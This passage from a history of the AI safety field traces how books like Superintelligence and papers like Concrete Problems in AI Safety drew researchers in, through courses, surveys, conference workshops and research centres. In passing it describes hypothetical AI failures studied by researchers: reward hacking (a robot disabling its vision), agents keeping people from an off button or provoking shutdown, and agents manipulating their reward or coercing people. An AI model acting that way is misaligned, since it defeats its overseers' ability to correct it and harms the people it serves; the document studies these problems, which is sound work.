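DeChant and Dorst both invited students to disagree with Bostrom, DeChant through the choice of critics and Dorst through three weeks on IQ. Hazan's list has a section of criticism, including the article by LeCun and Zador and a talk called *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. The law casebook includes questions about why worries about AI "might be overblown" and why people might underappreciate them. Students in any of these courses can get top marks while rejecting the argument, and can pass without doing the reading.

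Course evaluations are weak evidence of whether a course changes students' minds. In Barak's course, 44 of the 65 students responded, and they rated it 4.43 out of 5 overall, compared with a departmental average of 3.99 (Harvard, 2025). These ratings are evidence of good teaching, but a student who thought the risks were exaggerated could also have given the course full marks. To measure a change in views, a teacher would have to ask students about the argument before and after the course, and ask the same questions of similar students taking a different one.

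The comparison group would be essential because people who choose a safety course are often interested already. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students on the Harvard course, introduced themselves in a blog post. Jay Chooi was helping to run a student group on AI safety and already liked Barak's writing on the subject. Natalia Siwek had read *The Alignment Problem* over the summer, though no course had assigned it to her. The book isn't in Barak's reading lists either, so even a complete database of university courses would not show that she had read it.

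## Books or technical papers: what draws machine learning researchers in

Teachers of technical AI safety now mostly assign research papers instead of the five books. Papers may also be better at drawing researchers into the subject. A book such as *Superintelligence* argues that a problem exists, while a technical agenda paper turns a concern about AI into a list of research problems, and a doctoral student can start on one without first deciding whether superhuman machines will ever exist.

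### From the paperclip machine to the vase

Bostrom's worry about badly specified goals illustrates the difference between books and technical papers. A machine learning researcher who found his paperclip example convincing in 2014 would still have had trouble turning it into an experiment, because it involved a superintelligent machine and none existed.

Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) put much the same worry in a form that researchers could test. The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They thought that extreme scenarios like those in *Superintelligence* could make the discussion needlessly speculative, and cited two academic critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, in support. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. Their main example is an imaginary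 office-cleaning robot.

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also damage the walls or short-circuit a socket, and nobody can list every such hazard in advance. Bostrom makes the same point about adding exceptions to the paperclip machine's orders, but his example involves a superintelligence that endangers humanity.

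Amodei and colleagues then look for a general remedy. One idea is to penalise any change to the room. If *s*₀ is the room's initial state, *s* its present state and *d* the distance between them, the robot would maximise

reward − λ *d*(*s*, *s*₀)

where λ sets how much changes matter. As an illustration, suppose that moving the box is worth 10, a detour around the vase costs 1, and a broken vase counts as one unit of change. Moving the box also changes the room, but by the same amount on either route, so it can be ignored. If λ is zero, the robot gets 10 for going straight ahead and 9 for the detour, and it breaks the vase. If λ is 2, going straight ahead is worth only 8, and the robot takes the detour.

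This remedy has a serious flaw. If someone repaints the walls, the room changes and the robot's total falls, which gives the robot a reason to stop them. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, since the painter would have come anyway. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The measure of distance is also a problem, because a spinning fan might count as either constant or constantly changing.

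Another idea is to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings. Information theory measures this as empowerment, which is roughly how much information an agent's choice of actions carries about what happens next. Oddly, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. The penalty might also lead the robot to break the vase now so that it can't break it later.

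A student could write a thesis on any of these failures. Amodei and colleagues also suggest a first experiment, in which researchers would give a simulated agent a simple goal such as moving a block, scatter vases around it in a new arrangement each time, and test whether it learns to avoid them without being explicitly told to. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, from the following year, includes a related task. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this task as getting from one place to another without leaving the surroundings in an irreversible state.

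Side effects are one of five problems in *Concrete Problems*, and the cleaning robot illustrates them all.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things people care about | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way nobody intended | Disables its own vision so that it sees no mess |
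| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trying something new does damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Uses its office methods on a factory floor |

Several of the proposed experiments use familiar tasks. To study oversight, researchers could have an agent learn an Atari game from a few direct rewards and otherwise use the score displayed on the screen. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recogniser that accurately estimates its uncertainty about noisy or accented speech.

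A speech researcher could therefore contribute to AI safety without leaving her subfield. This makes the field easy to enter, but it also makes it harder to tell whether researchers have changed what they work on, since they might continue much the same work under a new description. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature before 2016.

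A reader could agree with *Concrete Problems* without accepting the whole value misalignment argument, and could still dismiss *Superintelligence*. The paper deals with wrong objectives at length, but much less with the fourth premise, that a capable system will resist correction. Amodei and colleagues mention research on agents that block their own shutdown, and note that an agent whose reward depends on a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They call small accidents "a very concrete threat" and the risk of larger ones "more difficult to gauge".

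Researchers were still using the list in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces AI safety with the cleaning robot, alongside a 2022 list of "unsolved problems" by Hendrycks and others. The 2022 list is broader and includes monitoring AI systems and the safety of the settings in which people use them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original five problems with real cases to look for what such frameworks don't adequately address.

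### Two earlier agendas

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) came before *Concrete Problems* and set out a much broader technical agenda. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted the agenda with input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. It was the basis for an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures.

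The short-term priorities include unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. For computer scientists, the list has four headings:

- *Verification* is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- *Validity* is making sure that a system which meets them doesn't also do something unwanted.
- *Security* is preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
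- *Control* is keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

Validity covers the worry about wrong objectives. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner from the third edition of AIMA. Told to clean up as much dirt as possible, it will empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. But nobody can prove that a requirement is the right one, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check it against.

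The long-term priorities use the same four headings for much more capable systems. Here Russell and colleagues cite *Superintelligence* repeatedly, and not only to explain why the problem matters. They also draw research topics from it, including goals of limited scope, indirect ways of specifying goals, and designing an AI system together with the container meant to hold it. But most of these topics are still far from being ready for an experiment. For example, Russell and colleagues recommend experiments on simple systems that try to acquire resources, but they don't describe such a system. Amodei and colleagues, by contrast, specify the block and the vases.

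MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, was even harder for machine learning researchers to use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later agenda, reports that one of the MIRI agenda's questions was how to specify beneficial goals formally. MIRI's related papers cover topics such as how an agent should reason about an environment that contains it, and how it can be uncertain about the result of a calculation it hasn't finished.

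One of MIRI's problems is how a machine could prove that its improved successor is safe. This is difficult because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't straightforwardly prove that a similar system is reliable. The problem is well defined, but it suits a logician better than someone who trains neural networks. Amodei and colleagues describe MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own and say it had not focused much on modern machine learning. Soares and Fallenstein's list of open problems was therefore not guaranteed to attract machine learning researchers, who also needed problems that suited their existing skills and equipment.

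*Concrete Problems* drew partly on ideas and support from people connected with the books. Its robot that makes a mess to earn more reward for cleaning resembles Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. Amodei and colleagues trace the side-effects problem to a 2012 discussion by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, two years before *Superintelligence*. They thank Norvig for detailed feedback, and Ord and Dewey for helpful discussions. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, supported Paul Christiano's part of the work.

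Some of the ideas came from earlier informal writing on AI safety by Christiano and another of the six, Jacob Steinhardt, and from research into online advertising. In one of the paper's examples, an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to design a circuit that kept time, but it produced one that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer instead. The acknowledgements show that the two groups knew each other, but not that Bostrom's book prompted the paper.

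### What machine learning researchers liked reading

Amodei and colleagues expected discussing practical problems to be more productive than discussing extreme scenarios. In 2022 Gates and Collin Burns ran a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which suggests that machine learning researchers do prefer material about practical problems. Gates and Burns gave eight short texts and talks to 28 randomly selected authors from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. These researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

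The table gives the approximate ranking on each question, with ranges for ties. Gates and Burns omit Christiano's talk from their ranking for agreement.

| Author and reading | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gates, talk on researchers' views of AI | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on AI safety for language researchers | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
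| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Russell, *Of myths and moonshine* | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6–7 | – | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra, on alignment and deep learning | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Some of the researchers commented that they wanted empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who work on AI. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Machine learning researchers might be expected to have much the same complaints about *Superintelligence*.

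An author's expertise alone did not persuade researchers. Steinhardt, Schulman and Christiano had all worked on *Concrete Problems*, but researchers ranked Steinhardt's text first, Schulman's in the middle and Christiano's near the bottom. Russell's text also ranked in the middle, but its position depends on the texts it is compared with. When Field later compared it with three others, respondents rated it the most convincing.

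The study is weak evidence about books, because Gates and Burns didn't test any. They chose fairly short material and asked people to watch no more than 48 minutes of any talk. Carlsmith's talk is probably the closest to Bostrom in philosophical style and subject, so its low ranking suggests most of these researchers would not have enjoyed *Superintelligence*. But people who read a long book about AI risk have usually chosen to, and a book has room to answer objections that a talk must leave open.

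The winning text also barely discussed existential risk. Steinhardt's main point is that AI systems can change in kind as they grow. Few machine learning researchers would dispute that, and the part they read barely mentions alignment. Cotra and Carlsmith are much more direct about the danger, so it is unclear whether the researchers disliked how they argued or what they concluded. Finding out would require testing a technical text that argues that AI poses an existential risk and a philosophical one that doesn't.

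Gates and Burns did not ask whether any of the readings had changed people's minds, and people may rate a text highly because they already agreed with it. One commenter on the study guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and continue her career as before, but would learn from Gates's talk that alignment was a real subfield. Another thought that an uncontroversial introduction might make researchers more receptive to the main argument some months later. Both are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from a single set of ratings.

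The design had some smaller problems. The same people went through all eight items in a set order, so the early ones may have affected how they judged the rest. They also knew that Gates, whose own talk did well, helped run the study. Gates replied that the participants had seemed quite willing to criticise.

### What people in the field say brought them there

Another approach is to ask people already in the field how they got there, instead of showing texts to outsiders. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, did this in autumn 2020 with about 200 people, most of whom were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the survey for the foundation, mostly invited people they or their advisers expected to do a lot of good. Many longtermists work on AI risk, but this was not a survey of machine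 learning researchers.

Open Philanthropy guessed that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the survey. Respondents first wrote about their lives and named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Later they rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. "Helped a lot" counted for 10 points, "helped" for 3 and "slightly helped" for 1, and influences that had hindered them received negative points.

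By most measures, Bostrom's works were in the top group of influences, along with those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. The group also included 80,000 Hours, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and local and university groups. Rose concluded that some individuals' writing had mattered as much as entire organisations. His summary lists no technical paper among the leading influences.

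But writing as a whole mattered less than people and organisations. According to Open Philanthropy, respondents named 867 top factors, and about 38% of these were specific people, organisations, writings or meeting places. Within that 38%, organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, individuals 30% and writings 15%, so writings made up about 6% of all the factors named. Many of the other factors were things like a supportive family or an altruistic temperament.

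The survey can't isolate the effect of *Superintelligence*, because the summary groups all of Bostrom's works together. Credit from a philosophy student who became a longtermist after reading his papers on the distant future would be counted with credit from an engineer who read the book. The Future of Humanity Institute also scored well, and people who first encountered Bostrom's ideas there may have credited the institute instead of his writing.

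Timing also helped *Superintelligence*. Rose thinks most of the influences in the survey had their effect between 2015 and 2018, just after it came out. *Human Compatible* appeared in 2019, and *The Precipice* only months before the survey, so their absence from the top group is weak evidence about their influence.

The survey's main weakness as evidence about books is that it covers almost entirely success stories. A computer scientist who picked up *Superintelligence*, found it absurd and avoided the subject afterwards would not have been invited to take part. Rose did find that organisations and writings associated with the rationalists, an online community that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's essays, tended to attract more negative reactions than others, even when their overall effect was strongly positive. A book about superintelligence could easily have a similarly mixed reception.

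The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. The foundation ranked first or second when respondents saw its name on a list, but 13th or 15th when they had to think of influences unprompted. In a sample of 50, about a fifth contradicted themselves when they chose their most important influences a second time. Respondents had to judge what they would have done without a particular book or organisation, which is hard to know. But Bostrom's high position seems fairly reliable, because Rose included only influences that did well on several measures in the top group.

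The two studies are compatible because they surveyed different groups. Gates and Burns asked a random group of machine learning researchers what they liked, and most of them would never go on to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy asked people who had already committed to the long-term future. A book that bored most researchers could still appear near the top of Rose's list if it led the few others to change careers.

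Books can also bring people in through grants, and *Superintelligence* may have persuaded funders other than Musk. According to Oxford's REF case study, Open Philanthropy's chief executive named the book as one of the reasons he became convinced that AI risk was important. By 2020 the foundation had committed about $115 million to the subject. Oxford had an interest in making the book look influential, however. The case study also quotes a reader who said the book made them want to change fields and work on the control problem, but it doesn't record whether they did.

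### Whether the two routes compete

People often read books and technical papers at different ages. Open Philanthropy's respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20 on average, and 9% at 16 or younger. Few people of that age could follow a paper on reinforcement learning, but many could read *Life 3.0*. People like Natalia Siwek, who read *The Alignment Problem* before taking Harvard's safety course, start with a book and then learn from papers what to work on.

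This is also roughly what Bostrom wanted, since he hoped to break the control problem into pieces that academics could work on. *Research Priorities* took some of those pieces from his book, and Amodei and colleagues described similar ones in *Concrete Problems* in enough detail for a student to start work. So *Superintelligence* may have indirectly influenced even researchers who came to the field through *Concrete Problems*, though Armstrong's earlier work or a textbook's example of a vacuum cleaner may have influenced them as much.

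An established, sceptical researcher who knows AI safety only as the subject of a philosopher's book about superintelligence may not bother to read a paper on side effects. Amodei and colleagues seem to have seen this association as a liability, because they distance themselves from superintelligence scenarios on the second page of their paper. The comments Gates and Burns collected suggest they were right to do so. For such researchers, papers and conference workshops are probably a better introduction than any of the five books.

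People disagree about whether it helps alignment when technical papers attract researchers who aren't thinking about existential risk. Amodei and colleagues think that practical work on current systems will probably help with both short-term and long-term risks. If so, a student who only wants to stop robots from breaking vases is also helping with the problem Bostrom described, whatever she thinks of his book. Others worry that such researchers will choose problems that are easy to publish but irrelevant to existential risk. On that view, papers like *Concrete Problems* may recruit many more people than the books do, but fewer who work on existential risk.

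Neither study followed people from their first reading to their first alignment paper. A better survey would cover everyone who published an alignment paper in a given year and record what they had read beforehand, and in what order. It would include researchers who have never heard of longtermism, and it could show how many had read one of the books before they found a problem to work on.

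## Safety workshops at AI conferences, 2015–2020

A student who worked on one of the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also needed somewhere to present the results. AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. Most conferences set aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single subject that researchers propose and run. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers held at least a dozen workshops on AI safety or closely related questions of ethics.

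A workshop is a fairly weak sign of acceptance, because it shows only that a conference's organisers thought a subject worth a room for a day, whatever they thought of its claims. In its call for 2016 proposals, ICML described workshops as a place for "emerging and futuristic research topics". AI and Ethics was one of 15 workshops at the AAAI's 2015 conference, according to *Reports on the 2015 AAAI Workshop Program*, and another was about computer poker.

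Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conferences do. SafeAI, a workshop at the AAAI conference, gave each paper two or three reviewers in 2019 and also took position papers as short as two pages. In 2020 it received 45 submissions and accepted 30, but only 13 as full papers. The main conferences reject most submissions, but they accepted a few alignment papers. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, lists the original paper on assistance games among those at the main conference that year.

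### The Puerto Rico meeting

Most of these workshops came after a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute organised it half a year after *Superintelligence* came out, and it was probably the first large meeting between leading AI researchers and the books' authors. The group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people, including Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Ord. At the time, *Superintelligence* was the only one of the five books in print.

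The scientific committee included Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Two other members, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, had already chaired an AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, so some of the field's leaders had taken up the subject without prompting from Bostrom. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge helped pay for the meeting.

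One of the four main sessions, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about superintelligence. The others covered jobs, the route to human-level AI, and law. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom spoke about the future of research on superintelligence safety. Selman, Tallinn and Musk also gave talks in the superintelligence session. The organisers kept journalists out and asked participants not to repeat one another's remarks without permission, so there is little public evidence of how the researchers responded to Bostrom.

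The people who went to San Juan did not necessarily agree with Bostrom. The photograph also shows Tomaso Poggio, who had been sceptical about rapid progress three months earlier, and Richard Sutton, whose textbook teaches the standard model.

Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter that drew on the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) describes the letter as a call for the robust and beneficial development of AI, signed by leaders in universities and industry. Almost all researchers would support that aim whether or not they accepted the value misalignment argument, so even 8,000 signatures are weak evidence that they accepted it.

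The Puerto Rico meeting may have mattered more for the people it brought together. Jacob Steinhardt, Tom Dietterich and Adrian Weller, who were all there, ran a machine learning workshop the following year. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, and Richard Mallah later helped organise SafeAI, and Viktoriya Krakovna co-organised SafeML. But the institute presumably invited many of them because they already cared about the subject, and some would have organised something anyway.

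### The workshops and their organisers

The first AAAI workshop on AI and ethics opened in Austin three weeks after the Puerto Rico meeting, too soon for the meeting to have inspired it. MIRI had announced one of the workshop's papers the previous October, in *New paper* (2014).

The table lists the main events and, where recorded, the number of papers or talks at each. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

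| Date | Event | Organisers and sponsors | Papers | Wording of the call or description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | AI and Ethics, AAAI | Toby Walsh (editor) | 14 | "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" in a paper title |
| Feb 2016 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | Future of Life Institute took part | 11 | "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" |
| June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Steinhardt, Dietterich, Weller, three others | – | "robust and beneficial in the long run" |
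| July 2016 | Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, IJCAI | Michael Wooldridge, three others; Future of Life Institute | 11 talks | "superintelligence", "existential risk" |
| Dec 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS | Steinhardt, Weller, three others; CSER | 29 | Reliability and robustness only |
| Feb 2017 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | Walsh, five others | 10 talks | Value alignment |
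| Dec 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, three others | – | Value alignment |
| Feb 2018 | AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) | AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery | 61 | Value alignment, "human-level AI", "controlling AI" |
| Jan 2019 | SafeAI, AAAI | Huáscar Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, three others; CSER | 22 | AGI safety, reward hacking |
| May 2019 | SafeML, ICLR | Krakovna and others | 35 | Specification, robustness, assurance |
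| Aug 2019 | AISafety, IJCAI | Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Mallah, five others; CSER | – | Risks "up to and including" AGI |

AIES, a full conference, was more selective than the workshops. According to Springer Professional, it received 162 submissions in its first year and accepted 38% of them.

A few people ran most of the machine learning workshops. Steinhardt, one of the six who wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped run three, and Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud each helped run two. David Krueger, who as a master's student had failed to interest Bengio in AI risk, co-organised the 2017 workshop on aligned AI.

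Some of the support came from organisations that exist to reduce existential risk. CSER co-sponsored the NIPS workshop in 2016 and explained that such events "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". *The Second AAAI / ACM Annual Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (AIES, 2019) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among its sponsors, alongside Google, Facebook, IBM and America's National Science Foundation. Conn (2016) reports in *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* that holders of Future of Life Institute grants gave all the afternoon talks at the AAAI workshop of February 2016.

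The number of workshops therefore partly reflects how hard a small group was working to interest its colleagues. Some colleagues did respond, since a workshop needs authors and an audience. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, put attendance at SafeML at about 100, which she considered a good turnout. By comparison, NIPS as a whole had drawn almost 6,000 people in 2016.

### What the papers were about

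*Corrigibility*, the paper MIRI announced in 2014, is about the fourth premise of the value misalignment argument, that a capable machine will resist correction. Nate Soares and three colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They looked for an objective that would make an agent shut down when someone presses a button.

A simplified example shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing its task, and its designers add a reward for shutting down after someone presses the button. If the added reward is less than 10, the agent does better by keeping people away from the button; if it is more than 10, by provoking them into pressing it. At 10, the agent does equally well either way, but it gains nothing by keeping the button in working order or fitting one to any machine it builds. MIRI acknowledged in its summary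 that no proposal had met all the requirements and that the problem was still "wide-open".

This was an unusual subject at the Austin workshop. In the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics*, a participant recalls that nearly all the talks on ethical dilemmas used the trolley problem, in which a person can divert a train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The speakers asked, for example, whether a computer advising that person may lie about who is on the second track. Judging by their titles, about five of the 14 papers in AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* dealt with what Bostrom calls the control problem.

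A year later Jessica Taylor of MIRI presented *Quantilizers*, about a way to limit the damage from a wrong objective. An ordinary agent picks whichever action scores highest. A quantilizer starts from the range of actions that some trusted source, such as a person, might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. If an action that exploits a loophole has probability *p* in the original range, the quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most

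*p* / *q*

With *p* at one in a thousand and *q* at one in ten, the risk is at most one in a hundred. An agent that always maximises will choose the loophole every time if it scores highest. But the quantilizer also passes over most of the very best honest plans, and a one in a hundred chance is still too high if the loophole is a catastrophe.

Ryan Carey tested quantilization for SafeML in 2019. He altered three standard environments, including a pinball video game, so that the reward the agent saw differed from the true reward, the one its designer cared about. Krakovna reports that the quantilizing agent didn't exploit the difference. It earned more true reward in every environment than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and one that only imitated. Carey had built the loopholes himself, so the result doesn't show how often they occur elsewhere, but he could test the agents by experiment,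 which was impossible with Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip machine.

Krueger's paper at the same workshop is closer to Russell's ideas. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee can learn to predict better, or it can wake her early every morning so that the answer is nearly always yes. Krueger and his colleagues showed in experiments that some learning agents do have an incentive to make their task easier by changing the situation in this way, and proposed a way to avoid it. Russell's social network example in *Human Compatible*, published a few months later, works the same way.

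### Whether organisers dropped the books' vocabulary

Machine learning researchers in the pilot study by Gates and Burns disliked an emphasis on existential risk. Workshop organizers who wanted to attract such researchers therefore had a reason not to mention superintelligence, and they may have got safety into the conferences by dropping the books' vocabulary.

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild fits this account well. Two of its six organisers in June 2016 worked at MIRI, which had published an agenda on aligning superintelligence. But the call for papers, Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), uses self-driving cars and automated surgery as its examples. The only trace of the larger worry is the hope that AI will be "robust and beneficial in the long run", which repeats the wording of the open letter. The December description, in NIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits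 that hope and is about strengthening "reliability engineering". The 2017 abstract, in the ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, is much the same.

Some of the papers still addressed the larger worry. Krakovna's selection from the December workshop includes one by Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike about an agent with an incentive to manipulate the process by which it learns its reward. Another, from Russell's group, is about the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant in the off-switch game. A third is about agents that learn to avoid a disaster, forget it because they no longer experience it, and then repeat it. An engineer who thought *Superintelligence* was nonsense could have written the third paper, but perhaps would not have submitted it to a workshop with that title.

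Three of the same organisers were more direct a year later. Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues invited work on "value alignment" in *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* and asked how to build systems whose behaviour matches the values of society at large. They still did not mention superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) describes the workshop as more focused on the long term than the earlier ones. It concludes that near-term safety was now mainstream and that long-term safety was, as the institute hoped, "slowly going mainstream".

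At the general AI conferences the order was almost reversed, with the dramatic vocabulary coming first. The 2016 call reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists AI as a threat to humanity among its topics, and AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* includes the paper *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*. Michael Littman, who did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable, co-wrote another paper there. That July the organisers of the IJCAI workshop mentioned fears of an existential risk if superintelligence ever became a reality. They complained in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that much of the debate had taken place "in a scientific vacuum", without practising AI researchers.

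Those researchers often used the vocabulary to object to it. Toby Walsh, who chaired the 2017 AAAI workshop, gave a talk at the 2016 one on why the singularity may never happen. He argued that knowing more has not made people faster at learning languages, so machines might not get faster at improving themselves either. Even if they did, he said, each generation might gain only half as much as the one before, and the total gain would then approach a limit. According to Conn, members of the audience disagreed loudly. Tegmark got a laugh by pointing out that the two positions were consistent, since Walsh was saying the singularity might not happen and the audience was saying it might.

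By 2017 the AAAI organisers had replaced the line about threats and saviours. The topics in UNSW's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* include "value alignment in autonomous systems", and Russell sat on a panel about it. *What's Hot in AI & Ethics* (Goldsmith, 2017), a set of slides by Judy Goldsmith, another of the organisers, is dated the day after the workshop and still lists "Bostrom's paperclip scenario" under the heading "The Singularity Cha Cha".

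So the claim is about right for the machine learning conferences in 2016 and 2017 but wrong for AI as a whole. The dramatic terms had also returned by 2019, when the organisers of SafeAI and AISafety both listed the safety of AGI as a topic. The rest of their topics seem to come more from a technical paper, *Concrete Problems*, than from any of the books, since they include four of the paper's five problems, all except safe exploration.

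The newer terms are also harder to interpret. Someone who submitted to a workshop on superintelligence in 2016 had an opinion about superintelligence, but "value alignment" could mean many things. AIES's *Accepted Papers* for 2018 includes *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*. "Safety" was broader still. CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports that a team from IBM won the best paper award at SafeAI in 2019 for detecting hidden back doors in neural networks, which is a security problem.

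SafeML is the only event where an organiser, Krakovna, sorted the papers by subject. She and her colleagues accepted 35 papers, of which she classed five as work on long-term safety or value alignment, including a proposal for regulating AI companies. Counting all 35 as uptake of the books' argument would therefore overstate it sevenfold. Fourteen papers were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Speakers on one of the panels thought such work could help with alignment, because an agent that exploits a flaw in its reward has in effect found an adversarial example for it. They also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not carry over.

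## Research centres founded by or around the authors

Several of the organisations that ran or paid for the safety workshops had links to the books. Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell each founded a research organisation before publishing his book on AI risk, and two more organisations at Cambridge grew up around some of the same people.

| Organisation | Founded | Main early funder | Founder's or member's book | Years from founding to book |
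|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2005 | James Martin | *Superintelligence*; *The Precipice* | 9; 15 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | None | – |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Elon Musk | *Life 3.0* | 3 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley | 2016 | Open Philanthropy | *Human Compatible*; *The Alignment Problem* | 3; 4 |
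| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | 2016 | Leverhulme Trust | None | – |

If an author wrote a book at a research centre, the book can't have led to that centre's founding, but it could later bring the centre money and applicants. *Superintelligence* came out early enough to have helped the two centres that opened in 2016.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute began in 2005 as a three-year project. Its first funder was James Martin, a writer on technology who gave Oxford more than £70 million that year. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, this was the largest gift in the university's history, and only a small part of it went to the institute. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its existence, puts Martin's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000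 a year, in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). In the early years that paid for three researchers besides Bostrom. The institute drew on philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics.

AI was not the institute's main subject at first. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg says staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. As late as 2013–2016, the reinsurance company Amlin gave the institute £0.9 million, partly to study what might happen if insurers all relied on the same flawed catastrophe models.

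*Superintelligence* grew out of the institute's work. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI became a book of its own. A study group at the institute discussed the drafts. People at the institute's first conference on AI received an early manuscript in January 2011, so some AI researchers may have read his argument three years before the book went on sale. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke at the conference. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

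### What *Superintelligence* did for the institute

Sandberg writes that the institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. His figures for its main sources up to 2016 add up to about £4.2 million, 60% of it from Martin's school at Oxford. In 2015 its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants. The European Research Council gave €2 million for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together more than three times the £4.2 million total.

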